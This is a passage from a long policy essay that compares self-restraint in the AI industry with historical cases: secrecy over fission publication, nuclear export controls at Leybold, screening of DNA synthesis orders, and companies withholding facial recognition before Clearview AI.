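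By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a better method than persuading authors one at a time. He got the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to set up a committee on publications, and asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Committee members reviewed the papers by post, released the harmless ones and sent the sensitive ones only to selected researchers. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks he controlled all American publication on fission, without any law or government involvement.

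The same community had failed to agree a year earlier. By June 1940 France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, who would have opposed the plan six months before, told Breit that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The main foreign competitors had also stopped publishing, so an American who kept quiet was unlikely to lose credit to them. Breit's plan required only a few editors to cooperate, while Szilard's had required every laboratory to do so.

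So a profession can restrain itself without a binding rule, at least in wartime and when silence does its members little harm. But the physicists restrained only publication, and Szilard and Fermi kept working towards a reactor. The closest equivalent in AI is a company that keeps its methods secret but still builds a more capable model.

### What the silence achieved

The most valuable secret may have been a measurement that Fermi and a colleague made in spring 1940. They found that carbon, in the form of graphite, could serve as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi "really lost his temper". But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had given up on secrecy in 1939, now asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

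Later that year German physicists measured the same property and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Soviet scientists also neglected carbon at first. Withholding the figure also misled an ally, as the British followed the French in preferring heavy water.

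Other historians think the mistake mattered less. Mark Walker has argued that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and that the army chose heavy water anyway because pure graphite would have cost too much. If so, the army would have learned little from the American figure. Even with a reactor, Germany would have been far from a bomb, and it never invested in building one on anything like the American scale. The secrecy may have delayed a German reactor, but the case that it prevented a German bomb is weak.

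When a whole field stops publishing at once, the silence also shows an attentive rival that the work is important, though not how to do it. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck. In early 1942 he searched foreign journals for reactions to the discovery and found none. He also noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter was probably not decisive, because spies were already sending Moscow reports of British research.

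### When governments took over

*A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, quotes the physicist Harnwell, who wrote that free research in nuclear physics ended abruptly in 1941. The work continued in secret "under the forced draft of military urgency and unlimited support". The US government paid for the research, decided who could take part, and allowed most scientists to know only what their own task required, none of which Breit's committee could do. In 1946 Congress made it a crime to disclose atomic secrets.

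Even so, spies inside the project passed information about the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949, four years after the first American test. A binding secrecy rule, backed by a wartime army, had delayed the spread of the weapon by a few years.

The purpose of secrecy had also changed. Szilard had wanted to keep the atomic bomb from Hitler, while the government wanted to build it first and, once it had, decided how to use it. Before the war ended, Szilard, James Franck and other scientists in Chicago warned officials that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret. According to the CERN Courier, they expected that many nations and non-governmental groups would be able to make bombs if they could get fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. They therefore wanted international control of the material. Later efforts to stop the spread of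 nuclear weapons have concentrated on that material and the equipment for making it.

### European suppliers to Pakistan and Iraq

Private companies made much of that equipment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, began by stealing designs and a list of about 100 suppliers from a European enrichment company in the Netherlands. Enrichment turns ordinary uranium into reactor fuel or, if taken far enough, bomb material. Firms and agents from at least seven countries, including Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, took part in the trade. Khan boasted that suppliers "literally begged us to buy their equipment", according to an Arms Control Association article. With so many sellers, one company's refusal would have made little difference.

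The German company Leybold, known for part of this period as Leybold-Heraeus, made vacuum pumps, furnaces and related dual-use machines for ordinary customers in many industries. Gotthard Lerch, an engineer there from 1972 to 1985, later testified in court about its business with Pakistan. *Defendant Testifies on Relationship with A.Q. Khan in Export Control Trial* (2008), a cable from the US Consulate in Frankfurt, summarises his testimony. He said that a Pakistani delegation including Khan visited the company in 1976, that Leybold agreed to sell vacuum technology, and that he travelled to Pakistan twice a year between 1977 and 1981 to give technical advice. He also said it had never crossed his mind that the equipment was for anything but nuclear energy. The American diplomats remarked that he did not explain how he could advise on the goods without knowing what the deals were about. German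 trade authorities had investigated him over sales to Pakistan in the late 1970s, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Trial Promises a Look Into the Nuclear Black Market*, prosecutors never charged him.

Iraq bought from Leybold too. *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993) reports that, after the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors linked two of the company's welding machines to Iraq's secret enrichment programme. Leybold said its staff had not known what the machines were for. This is partly believable, because Iraq routinely disguised its purchases, and two officials of its weapons programme who visited Leybold in 1982 hid their real interest. But *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002) describes an Iraqi report on negotiations in the mid-1980s which makes clear that Leybold officials knew a proposed foundry was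 for nuclear weapons. Iraq decided not to buy the foundry. American and German investigations led to no successful prosecutions, and Leybold denied knowingly supplying a weapons programme.

At least one supplier was more suspicious than its regulator, but it took a government order to stop the sale. Consarc, a company in New Jersey, warned the US Commerce Department that Iraq might use its furnaces for weapons. Officials told the company in 1989 that it did not need an export licence. The White House stopped the shipment in June 1990, after the Pentagon intervened, according to the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks exports useful for weapons.

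### Leybold starts refusing orders

In October 1990 Leybold brought in new management to change how it exported. Some staff, including a very senior official, lost their jobs. The company set up an export control office in May 1991, and in March 1992 its board published a charter that put stopping the spread of nuclear weapons ahead of commercial interests. Leybold would refuse even a legal sale if it had reason to believe the customer would use the product for nuclear weapons or missiles to carry them. The policy applied mainly to countries outside the non-proliferation treaty or without full international inspections, and to others the company considered sensitive.

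To apply the charter, Leybold's staff answered 26 questions about a customer, such as whether the buyer was offering unusually good terms or would keep Leybold's engineers out of parts of the plant. The shipping department could not release any product without the export office's signature. By 1993 the office had handled about 3,500 cases and turned down many orders.

Albright reports that the policy cost Leybold tens of millions of Deutschmarks in lost business. The company refused to start up a furnace it had already sold to India, and paid a substantial penalty. American officials had advised against the work but had no legal power over it. An Indian official warned that India might reconsider doing any business with the company. Leybold expected to earn back its losses elsewhere.

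Leybold had good commercial reasons to try. Press reports about its exports had cost it significant business in Japan and the United States, and American officials were criticising it openly. The models in the previous section leave out this pressure from customers. But the pressure came years after the sales to Pakistan and Iraq, and only because journalists, inspectors and governments had exposed them. Germany was also tightening its export law at the time, so Leybold's example cannot show that reputation alone would have been enough. Some American officials called the company hypocritical.

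How much the refusals achieved depended on who else could supply the customer. In 1992 Leybold told an Israeli nuclear research centre that it would no longer provide spare parts for about 100 pumps it had sold over 20 years. The centre replied that it could not get compatible heating elements from anyone else, and that some pumps might "come to an abrupt and permanent end". Changing supplier would have meant buying new pumps. After Leybold turned down an Indian order, the same request came from a trading company in Bangkok and then from a firm in Moscow. Leybold refused those too, and its export manager said this had happened "more than once". The repeated attempts suggest that the buyer could not easily find a substitute, though a competitor with no record of refused orders might have sold to the Bangkok company without suspicion. It is unclear how many refused customers eventually bought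 elsewhere.

Leybold also needed information that only governments had, because a company can't refuse dangerous customers unless it can recognise them. It struggled to get reliable, current facts about buyers from the German and US governments, since neither kept a central database of front companies and much of what they knew was classified.

The company also could not take back what former employees knew. Lerch had left in 1985, before the reforms, and founded his own firm in Switzerland. According to a South African government report described in BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?*, he ordered components in South Africa for countries such as Pakistan. In 2008 a German court sentenced him to five and a half years in prison after he admitted illegally exporting vacuum technology between 1999 and 2003. DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008) reported that he had advised Libyans on the piping for an enrichment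 plant. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reported that he was unlikely to spend more time in prison because the authorities planned to count the time he had already spent in custody and on trial.

### Germany tightens its law

German export law had been weak. The Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's organisation, notes that many cases over illegal deliveries to Iraq and Libya ended in no conviction or minor penalties because of the law at the time. Helmut Kohl's cabinet approved ten new measures in February 1991. It was under intense pressure from national and world opinion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Moves to Stem Illegal Exports* (1991).

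The federal government described the finished reform in a report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1992). Courts could now impose up to 15 years in prison for the worst offences, and the state could seize all the proceeds of an illegal export instead of just the profit. Each exporter had to make a board member, managing director or partner personally responsible for its controls. A catch-all clause required a licence for any product, however ordinary, if the exporter knew the buyer would use it to make weapons. The licensing office grew from about 70 people to 228, and parliament approved another 202 posts. Inspections of exporters rose from 405 in 1989 to 1,051 in 1991.

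The government said that exporters broadly supported the reform because a few criminals were damaging the reputation of several thousand law-abiding firms. It also used an early warning system to tell companies about suspicious purchase attempts, which partly met Leybold's need for information.

Germany introduced many of these controls alone. It admitted that they put its companies at a competitive disadvantage and that the reform could succeed only if all the important exporting countries applied similar standards. Here a government was making the replacement claim about other governments. Enforcement within Germany was also imperfect. A paper for the US Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States mentioned reports that German companies were still supplying Syria, Iraq and Iran after the reform.

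### Rules shared by suppliers

Governments had already begun to work together on this problem. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, bars its members from supplying material or specialised equipment for making bomb fuel to states without nuclear weapons unless international inspectors can check the resulting material. According to MCIS CNS's *Export Controls* (2010), a group of exporting countries called the Zangger Committee began meeting in 1971 to work out what this rule covered. It drew up a list of items whose sale triggers inspections.

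The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, went further. By 1993 its members required inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear activities before they would supply specialised nuclear items. They had also agreed on a list of 65 dual-use items, including some that Iraq had bought on the open market. Albright and Gray counted more than 25 members at the time. Brazil, China and India, all newer suppliers, did not belong. Brazil and China have since joined, but India has not.

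The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are political commitments between governments, and no court can enforce them. They become binding on a company when its government writes them into national law. When member governments all do this, a German firm that refuses an order has less reason to fear that a French or Japanese competitor will take it. Firms in countries outside the Group can still take the order, and customers can still hide behind intermediaries.

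Companies that build nuclear power plants later wrote rules for themselves too. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, brought them together in 2008. Its *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct* (2011) announced that nine companies from six countries had adopted a set of principles. They agreed to check, before signing a contract, that the buyer's country had, or was developing, the laws and regulators needed to run a plant safely. They also promised to design plants that made it harder to divert material to weapons, and to tell their governments and, where appropriate, one another about serious concerns. Lawyers sat in on every discussion to make sure the competitors did not exchange commercially sensitive information. Amodei mentions this kind of legal difficulty for AI companies.

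The *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015) were a modest form of self-regulation. They state that they "create no legal duty", and on weapons they mostly commit companies to obey the export laws that already bind them. They added more on safety, waste and compensation for accidents. In these areas, *A common high standard for nuclear power plant exports* (Perkovich and Radzinsky, 2013) found that no single international agreement covered all the risks. The principles had no inspectors of their own, whereas the operators of nuclear plants inspect one another.

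China National Nuclear Corporation joined early talks but did not adopt the code, according to AFP's *Nuclear plant firms adopt landmark code of conduct* (2011), which described competition for reactor contracts as fierce. A Carnegie expert told AFP that "this is not a denial regime". Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* notes that 12 companies had signed by the time Carnegie suspended the project in 2016. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, has published a renewed commitment by three Japanese companies. Carnegie's account mentions no sale that a company refused because of the code, so there is little evidence that the code changed who could buy a reactor.

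### Kennedy's forecast and the nine nuclear states

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, warned that without an agreement to end nuclear tests there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today nine countries have them, as China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined the original four. South Africa built a few weapons and then dismantled them.

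Kennedy gave those numbers while arguing for a test ban, which he partly secured that August, so they were not a neutral prediction. But many officials at the time shared his fear, and far fewer countries built the bomb than could have.

Making fissile material is expensive and difficult. In 1993, half a century after the first project, Albright and Gray still described building nuclear weapons as "a very costly, hazardous, and difficult venture". The cost and difficulty have kept poor countries and, so far, every terrorist group from building them. But they cannot explain why West Germany, Japan, Sweden and Canada did not build weapons, because these countries had the industry and the scientists to do so.

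Alliances are a better explanation for several of these countries. West Germany and Japan had an American promise of protection, which reduced their need for a bomb and gave them something to lose by building one. The United States used the same influence in the 1970s to press South Korea and Taiwan to stop work towards weapons. Sweden had no formal alliance and gave up its programme anyway, so protection was not the only reason countries held back.

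The non-proliferation treaty gave countries some assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons either, and it brought in inspectors. It worked best on governments already willing to forgo these weapons. Iraq belonged to the treaty throughout its secret programme, and North Korea joined and later left. Because the treaty took effect only in 1970, it also cannot explain all of the difference between Kennedy's numbers for that year and the actual count.

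Export controls mattered most for countries that wanted a bomb but could not make all the equipment themselves. After years of foreign purchases, Iraq still had no weapon in 1991. One of its Leybold welders sat unused because the embargo imposed after the invasion of Kuwait had held up parts it needed. Pakistan succeeded despite the controls of the time and tested weapons in 1998. Controls delayed both programs, and in Iraq the delay left time for a war and inspections to end the program.

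Private restraint probably contributed least to limiting the spread of the bomb. Breit's censorship ended long before Kennedy spoke, and Leybold changed its policy in 1990, so neither can explain why so few countries had the bomb by 1975. In the years Kennedy was worried about, European firms more often contributed to the spread than restrained it. Leybold's later refusals may have slowed some buyers, but they worked alongside stricter law, and withholding a pump mattered mainly because fissile material is hard to make.

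These factors depend on each other, so their separate contributions can't be calculated. Export controls work because the material is hard to make, and the treaty provides the inspections that the supplier rules require. But some countries could have built a bomb and chose not to, which suggests that reducing the demand for weapons did at least as much as restricting the supply.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

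Nuclear controls rely on a scarce material, enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and nobody can copy. A trained AI model is a file, so anyone who obtains it can copy it at almost no cost. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material, since governments can count them and restrict their sale. But running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Once a company releases an open-weight model, it cannot stop people from using it by withholding parts or supplies.

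Nuclear suppliers also have few customers. Leybold's export office could examine about 3,500 cases in two years, with a form for each and a signature before shipping. A large AI company handles far more requests than that every minute, most of them from people whose purpose it cannot check. It has to rely on automatic filters for judgements that Leybold's staff made using a file on the customer. However, an AI company that runs its models on its own computers can watch how people use them and cut off an account, while Leybold could not monitor a pump after it left the factory.

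AI also differs from nuclear technology in who owns it. Governments owned the bombs and most of the plants that made material for them, and they could pay for secrecy without needing to make a profit. The American physicists of 1940 gave up publications, and within two years many of them were working for the state. Frontier AI developers are private companies with investors to repay, and the governments that might restrain them are also their customers. A government that wanted the kind of control over AI that it took over nuclear physics would have to take it from companies already selling to the public.

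## DNA synthesis: companies that screen their orders

In July 1974 eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risk. Researchers had just learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and the group feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. The request went further than the American physicists had gone in 1940, when they stopped publishing but kept experimenting. No law required scientists to comply, but as far as anyone knows, they all did.

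In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories, and a few remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these rules into guidelines in 1976.

The biologists competed mostly for discoveries. The moratorium covered every laboratory at once and lasted seven months, so nobody who complied fell far behind. Hardly any company had money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, but Genentech, the first company founded to exploit it, did not open until April 1976.

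Commercial competition soon tested the rules. By 1977 Genentech and university teams at Harvard and in San Francisco were racing to make insulin in bacteria. The NIH guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH funding. The San Francisco team put the gene in a carrier that the NIH had not yet approved, and later destroyed the results. The Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory because it needed a more secure building for its work. Genentech, which won the race in 1978, avoided the strictest requirements by making the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying human DNA.

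The feared illnesses never appeared, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years, so the moratorium probably prevented little harm. The moratorium is good evidence that a small profession can hold back together for a few months, but it doesn't help much in predicting how companies would behave. Berg later warned that scientists have to make such agreements early, before company scientists dominate a field.

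### What the companies sell and what they check

Making genes from chemicals has since become an industry. A customer sends a company a DNA sequence, written in four letters that stand for DNA's four chemical units, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use these molecules to develop medicines, vaccines and crops. Some companies also sell benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The US market was worth $1.6 billion in 2024, according to *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), a report that argues for compulsory screening.

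Nearly all orders are harmless, but a few contain sequences that could help someone make a dangerous virus, which is little more than genetic instructions in a protective coat. Scientists have published the instructions for many viruses, and in 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how that experiment prompted the first private efforts to prevent misuse. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimates that about 30,000 people have the skills to assemble a virus that could cause a pandemic. A single mistaken sale of DNA could, at worst, supply the material for an epidemic, whereas a pump from Leybold was one part of a large weapons programme.

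Companies that screen their orders use software to compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and they check who the customer is. If the software finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Screening software is cheap, and some of it is free, but people skilled enough to judge an ambiguous match cost more. Nearly all the suppliers and customers Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest burden was uncertainty about what counts as good enough screening. Suppliers did not know whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists did not know which orders suppliers would flag or what documents would clear them.

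### Five competitors agree on a protocol

In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). DNA synthesis companies spent the next three years discussing what to do, among themselves and with the FBI and other government agencies.

The companies disagreed at first about how thoroughly to screen orders. In 2009 a mostly German trade group wrote a code of conduct that required an expert to review suspicious matches. Two larger firms, DNA2.0 and GENEART, proposed a faster and cheaper check that relied on software alone. Competition could then have driven companies to weaken their screening, but after criticism the two firms joined a stricter agreement.

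That agreement created the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in November 2009. Its five founders were Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. They held 80% of the market between them, as European Biotechnology Science and Industry News reported in *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). Under its Harmonized Screening Protocol, each member promised to

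- screen the complete sequence of every gene order against a shared database of regulated pathogens, among others;
- check its customers;
- keep records;
- refuse suspicious orders and report them; and
- obey the relevant laws.

The founders invited other companies to join, and the consortium had 23 members by 2022. Applicants had to show that they could screen orders, but the consortium did not test or inspect them again after they joined. The reactor exporters' principles and many other industry codes had the same weakness.

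The consortium still represents most of the world's capacity, but Hovde and colleagues report an expert estimate that about 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. A determined attacker needs only one seller, so 80% coverage protects less than it would if harm were proportional to sales. A buyer refused by one company can try another within days, so the replacement time *T* is close to zero and a refusal on its own delays very little.

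A refusal can still be useful even if another company then fills the order. If the company that refuses also reports the order, the police have a lead. The buyer may also not know which sellers screen, and so risks being reported with each new attempt. A supplier's refusal is therefore more useful when its competitors might also refuse. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds biosecurity work, has made keeping buyers uncertain about which sellers screen one of its goals for 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

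### How a supplier that skips screening can win the order

Suppose two companies sell the same piece of DNA for $100 and each spends $92 making it. One screens its orders with software that costs 50 cents an order. It also has to review 2% of orders at $100 each, which adds an average of $2 an order. Its profit falls from $8 to $5.50. The other company can cut its price to $98 and still earn $6. It also delivers faster, because no order waits for review, and it never has to turn a customer away.

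These numbers are invented, but people in the business take the problem seriously. Jason Gammack runs Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes synthetic DNA and screens its orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he writes that "providers that skip screening may win the order." He expects that some company will eventually put money ahead of voluntary guidance.

The cost of screening matters more for bulk orders than for long or difficult sequences. Four companies (Integrated DNA Technologies, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the bulk trade, where customers choose suppliers on price and speed. Scientists told Hovde and colleagues that American laboratories send more and more of their cheap bulk orders to China. Some Chinese suppliers belong to the consortium, but only one had declared that it followed the US government's screening framework. Dozens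 of smaller companies make long or difficult sequences, which cost so much to produce that screening is a small part of the total. These companies often work closely enough with customers to know what the DNA is for.

The competitive pressure is moderate, and many companies have screened voluntarily since 2009. This counts against the claim that companies will not hold back, or will not do so for long. Companies screen partly because it costs far less than giving up a whole line of business, and partly because they fear for their industry's reputation. Industry representatives have said that even a near miss could be devastating if the public blamed gene synthesis. But this fear does not restrain every company equally, because a company that skips screening still benefits from the trust that its competitors earn by screening.

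### The test of 38 suppliers

Esvelt's group at MIT tested the screening system in October 2023, with the FBI's approval, and reported the results in 2024. The group ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed an estimated 50 million people, from 38 companies. The person placing the orders had no ties to influenza research. Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026) adds that the organisation named as the buyer did no laboratory experiments and that the delivery address had no laboratory, both of which should have prompted questions.

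Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped DNA. Esvelt (2024) said in Senate testimony that the deliveries contained enough DNA to make the infectious virus three times over. The American Council on Science and Health reports that only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, and that 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test shipped fragments.

So 24 of the 25 companies outside the consortium also shipped the orders. Members and outsiders failed at almost the same rate, 92% and 96%. Competition was not the whole problem, because most members missed the orders despite having promised to screen, rather than catching them and losing the business to outsiders. A law that only required every company to screen to the 2023 standard would have changed little in this test.

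The members' screening may still have been useful, because the researchers disguised their orders and so tested how companies dealt with a buyer who was trying to deceive them. A careless buyer, like the Guardian's reporter in 2006, might well have had more trouble getting an order filled by a consortium member than by a company that did not screen. Thirteen members are also too few to detect a small difference between members and other companies.

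Esvelt did not put all the blame on the suppliers, many of which were screening orders voluntarily. The test appeared in Nature Communications in 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, it also exposed a gap in US regulations, which did not restrict the sale of what the researchers had ordered. Companies have since accepted much of the criticism. Gammack writes that responsible suppliers agree the current system is insufficient, and calls it "largely an honor system".

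Technological advances have continued to make screening harder. WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026) cites a 2025 study in *Science* that found AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could escape existing screening software, and reports that competing suppliers of that software then adopted an improved version together. Sentinel Bio warned in November 2026 that further advances were weakening current methods. It wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, compared with at most two of 38 in the 2023 test.

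### Companies ask for a law

Synthesis companies have responded by asking the government to regulate them. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which would direct the US Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed it, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. In June, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed the letter, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

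The AI companies gave up little by signing, because the law would bind other firms, and good screening would reduce the danger if one of their own models gave a user harmful biological advice. The DNA manufacturers' support is better evidence, because the law would subject them to audits and penalties. Their support fits the first payoff table above, in which each company would gain if something stopped both from cutting corners.

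Large companies might also want rules that small ones can't afford. Hovde and colleagues think this unlikely, since free tools exist and a newcomer's main obstacle in the bulk market is matching the low cost of producing at scale. They favour the law, but the request also comes from outside the big four, since Gammack's company specialises in long sequences. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also finds industry support for binding requirements but lists regulatory capture among the risks to manage.

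### What governments have done

The US government first issued guidance in 2010, a year after the companies wrote their own protocol. Most later measures have either not been binding or have bound only some buyers.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 | Synthesis companies | Voluntary |
| US framework, 2024 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Condition of funding, now replaced |
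| US national policy, November 2026 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Condition of funding, with penalties; in full force from October 2027 |
| California's AB 1864, September 2026 | Companies that make or sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state | Binding law |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Synthesis companies across the United States | Bills before Congress in November 2026 |
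| UK guidance, October 2024 | Suppliers and users in the UK | Voluntary |
| European Biotech Act | Products of concern in the EU | Still a proposal in April 2026 |

The 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed its screening rules. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump directed officials to revise or replace the framework and add ways to enforce it. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

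Under the new policy, a supplier must qualify for an approved list to sell to federally funded researchers. It must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and screen every sequence of 50 or more units. The screening software must have passed a check by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. NIST will also send test orders to suppliers, as Esvelt's group did. These checks address the failure of 2023 by requiring companies to show that their screening works. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

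The policy also covers benchtop machines. New ones must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that many older machines are already in use, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays her comments from a report in Science. Drew Endy of Stanford told Science that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

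The policy's main weakness, which the NIH guidelines shared in 1976, is that it reaches only people who take federal money. A privately funded laboratory can still buy from anyone. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone because running two systems is awkward, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy's preamble notes that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. The policy only partly removes that disadvantage, and a later president could withdraw it.

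California's law goes further in one respect, because it applies whoever the customer is. From 2027, a company may not make synthetic DNA in the state, or sell it to a customer there, unless it follows the 2024 federal framework and publicly declares that it does. The law's text, as posted on GovBuddy (*AB 1864*, 2026), makes every "should" in the framework a requirement. The state's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation, or about $1.8 million over a year. That could exceed what a small supplier saves by not screening, but the law relies on the supplier's own declaration and sets up no programme of test orders to check it. The law also specifies the September 2024 version of the framework, so it will not include the stronger federal checks of 2026 unless the legislature amends it.

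Five years earlier, in 2021, California's legislature had passed a bill requiring suppliers either to join the consortium or to show that their screening was at least as strict. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) reports that he objected to the way it would raise fees and doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules suited an international problem. The bill would have turned a private agreement into a legal standard, and the federal guidance already closely resembles the consortium's protocol. Voluntary restraint made regulation easier here because it gave officials a working system to copy and a group of companies that had already paid for it.

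Gammack praised California for acting but wants one national standard, since suppliers could easily route orders around a state's rules. The same problem exists between countries. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would place controls on listed synthetic sequences. EU member states have different screening rules or none, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The EU's economic and social committee wants to go further and license the people who may receive such products, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. In Britain, where screening is voluntary, ministers were considering legislation in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

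Hopkins notes that American rules on market access may spread screening to other countries through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. A Chinese or European company that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will have to meet the American standard, and may then find it simplest to screen all its orders. A country that buys a large share of the world's synthetic DNA can set terms for foreign sellers by itself, whereas the nuclear supplier states had to persuade one another. However, a supplier that sells only outside the United States can ignore the policy, and its customers may include buyers whom every other company has turned away.

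No one is known to have carried out an attack with a virus made from ordered DNA. Screening may have discouraged someone, but so may the difficulty of the laboratory work, and the 2023 test makes it hard to conclude that screening is the main reason.

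## Facial recognition: companies that declined to sell it

Google and Facebook had technology that could identify a stranger from a photograph, but they did not sell it to anyone, whereas DNA suppliers kept selling and tried to turn away dangerous buyers.

Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint, and looks for similar faceprints in a database. Its uses depend largely on the database. A phone checks its owner's face against one stored record, and a police force typically searches its own mugshots. A user with a database built from the whole internet could identify almost anyone, which helps both detectives looking for missing children and men stalking women.

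### What Google and Facebook withheld

ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* reports that Google put off launching face recognition in 2010 after critics warned of fraud and stalking. The company had just angered users with Buzz, a social network that revealed the people they emailed most.

In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told a conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Consumer Watchdog quotes the remark in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* but puts little trust in it. Schmidt later told an audience in Minnesota that the system could photograph a room and identify the people in it, the Star Tribune reported. It had a 50% chance of recognising someone from the front if at least 13 pictures of that person were online.

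IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011) reports that, apart from his worries about privacy, he found the technology's accuracy "very concerning" and feared that popularising it would lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences. So the prospect of regulation contributed to the restraint, even though no law required it.

Facebook used face recognition from 2010 to suggest which friends appeared in a user's photos. In early 2017 one of its engineers showed colleagues a phone strapped to a baseball cap that named the people he looked at, but Facebook did not release it. Andrew Bosworth, the company's technology chief, told staff in 2021 that identifying someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate, according to IAPP. Later that year Facebook shut down its photo-tagging system and deleted more than a billion faceprints, according to Digital Trends' *Meta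 accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*.

Google and Facebook lost little money by not selling face search, because they earned their money from advertising. But they kept publishing the science, unlike the American physicists of 1940. In 2014, Facebook researchers described a system that was nearly as good as people at judging whether two photographs showed the same face, and Google researchers published a better one in 2015. These papers left the next developer with much less to work out.

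### Clearview AI

That developer was a small company in New York. Hoan Ton-That, a programmer, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to the city's mayor Rudy Giuliani, founded the business that became Clearview AI in 2017. They needed very little:

- **Data.** Clearview copied photographs from public web pages without asking anyone, a practice called scraping. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. Her article, quoted in the forum thread *Sure, that might lead to a dystopian future or something, but* (2020), gave the size of the database as more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other sites.
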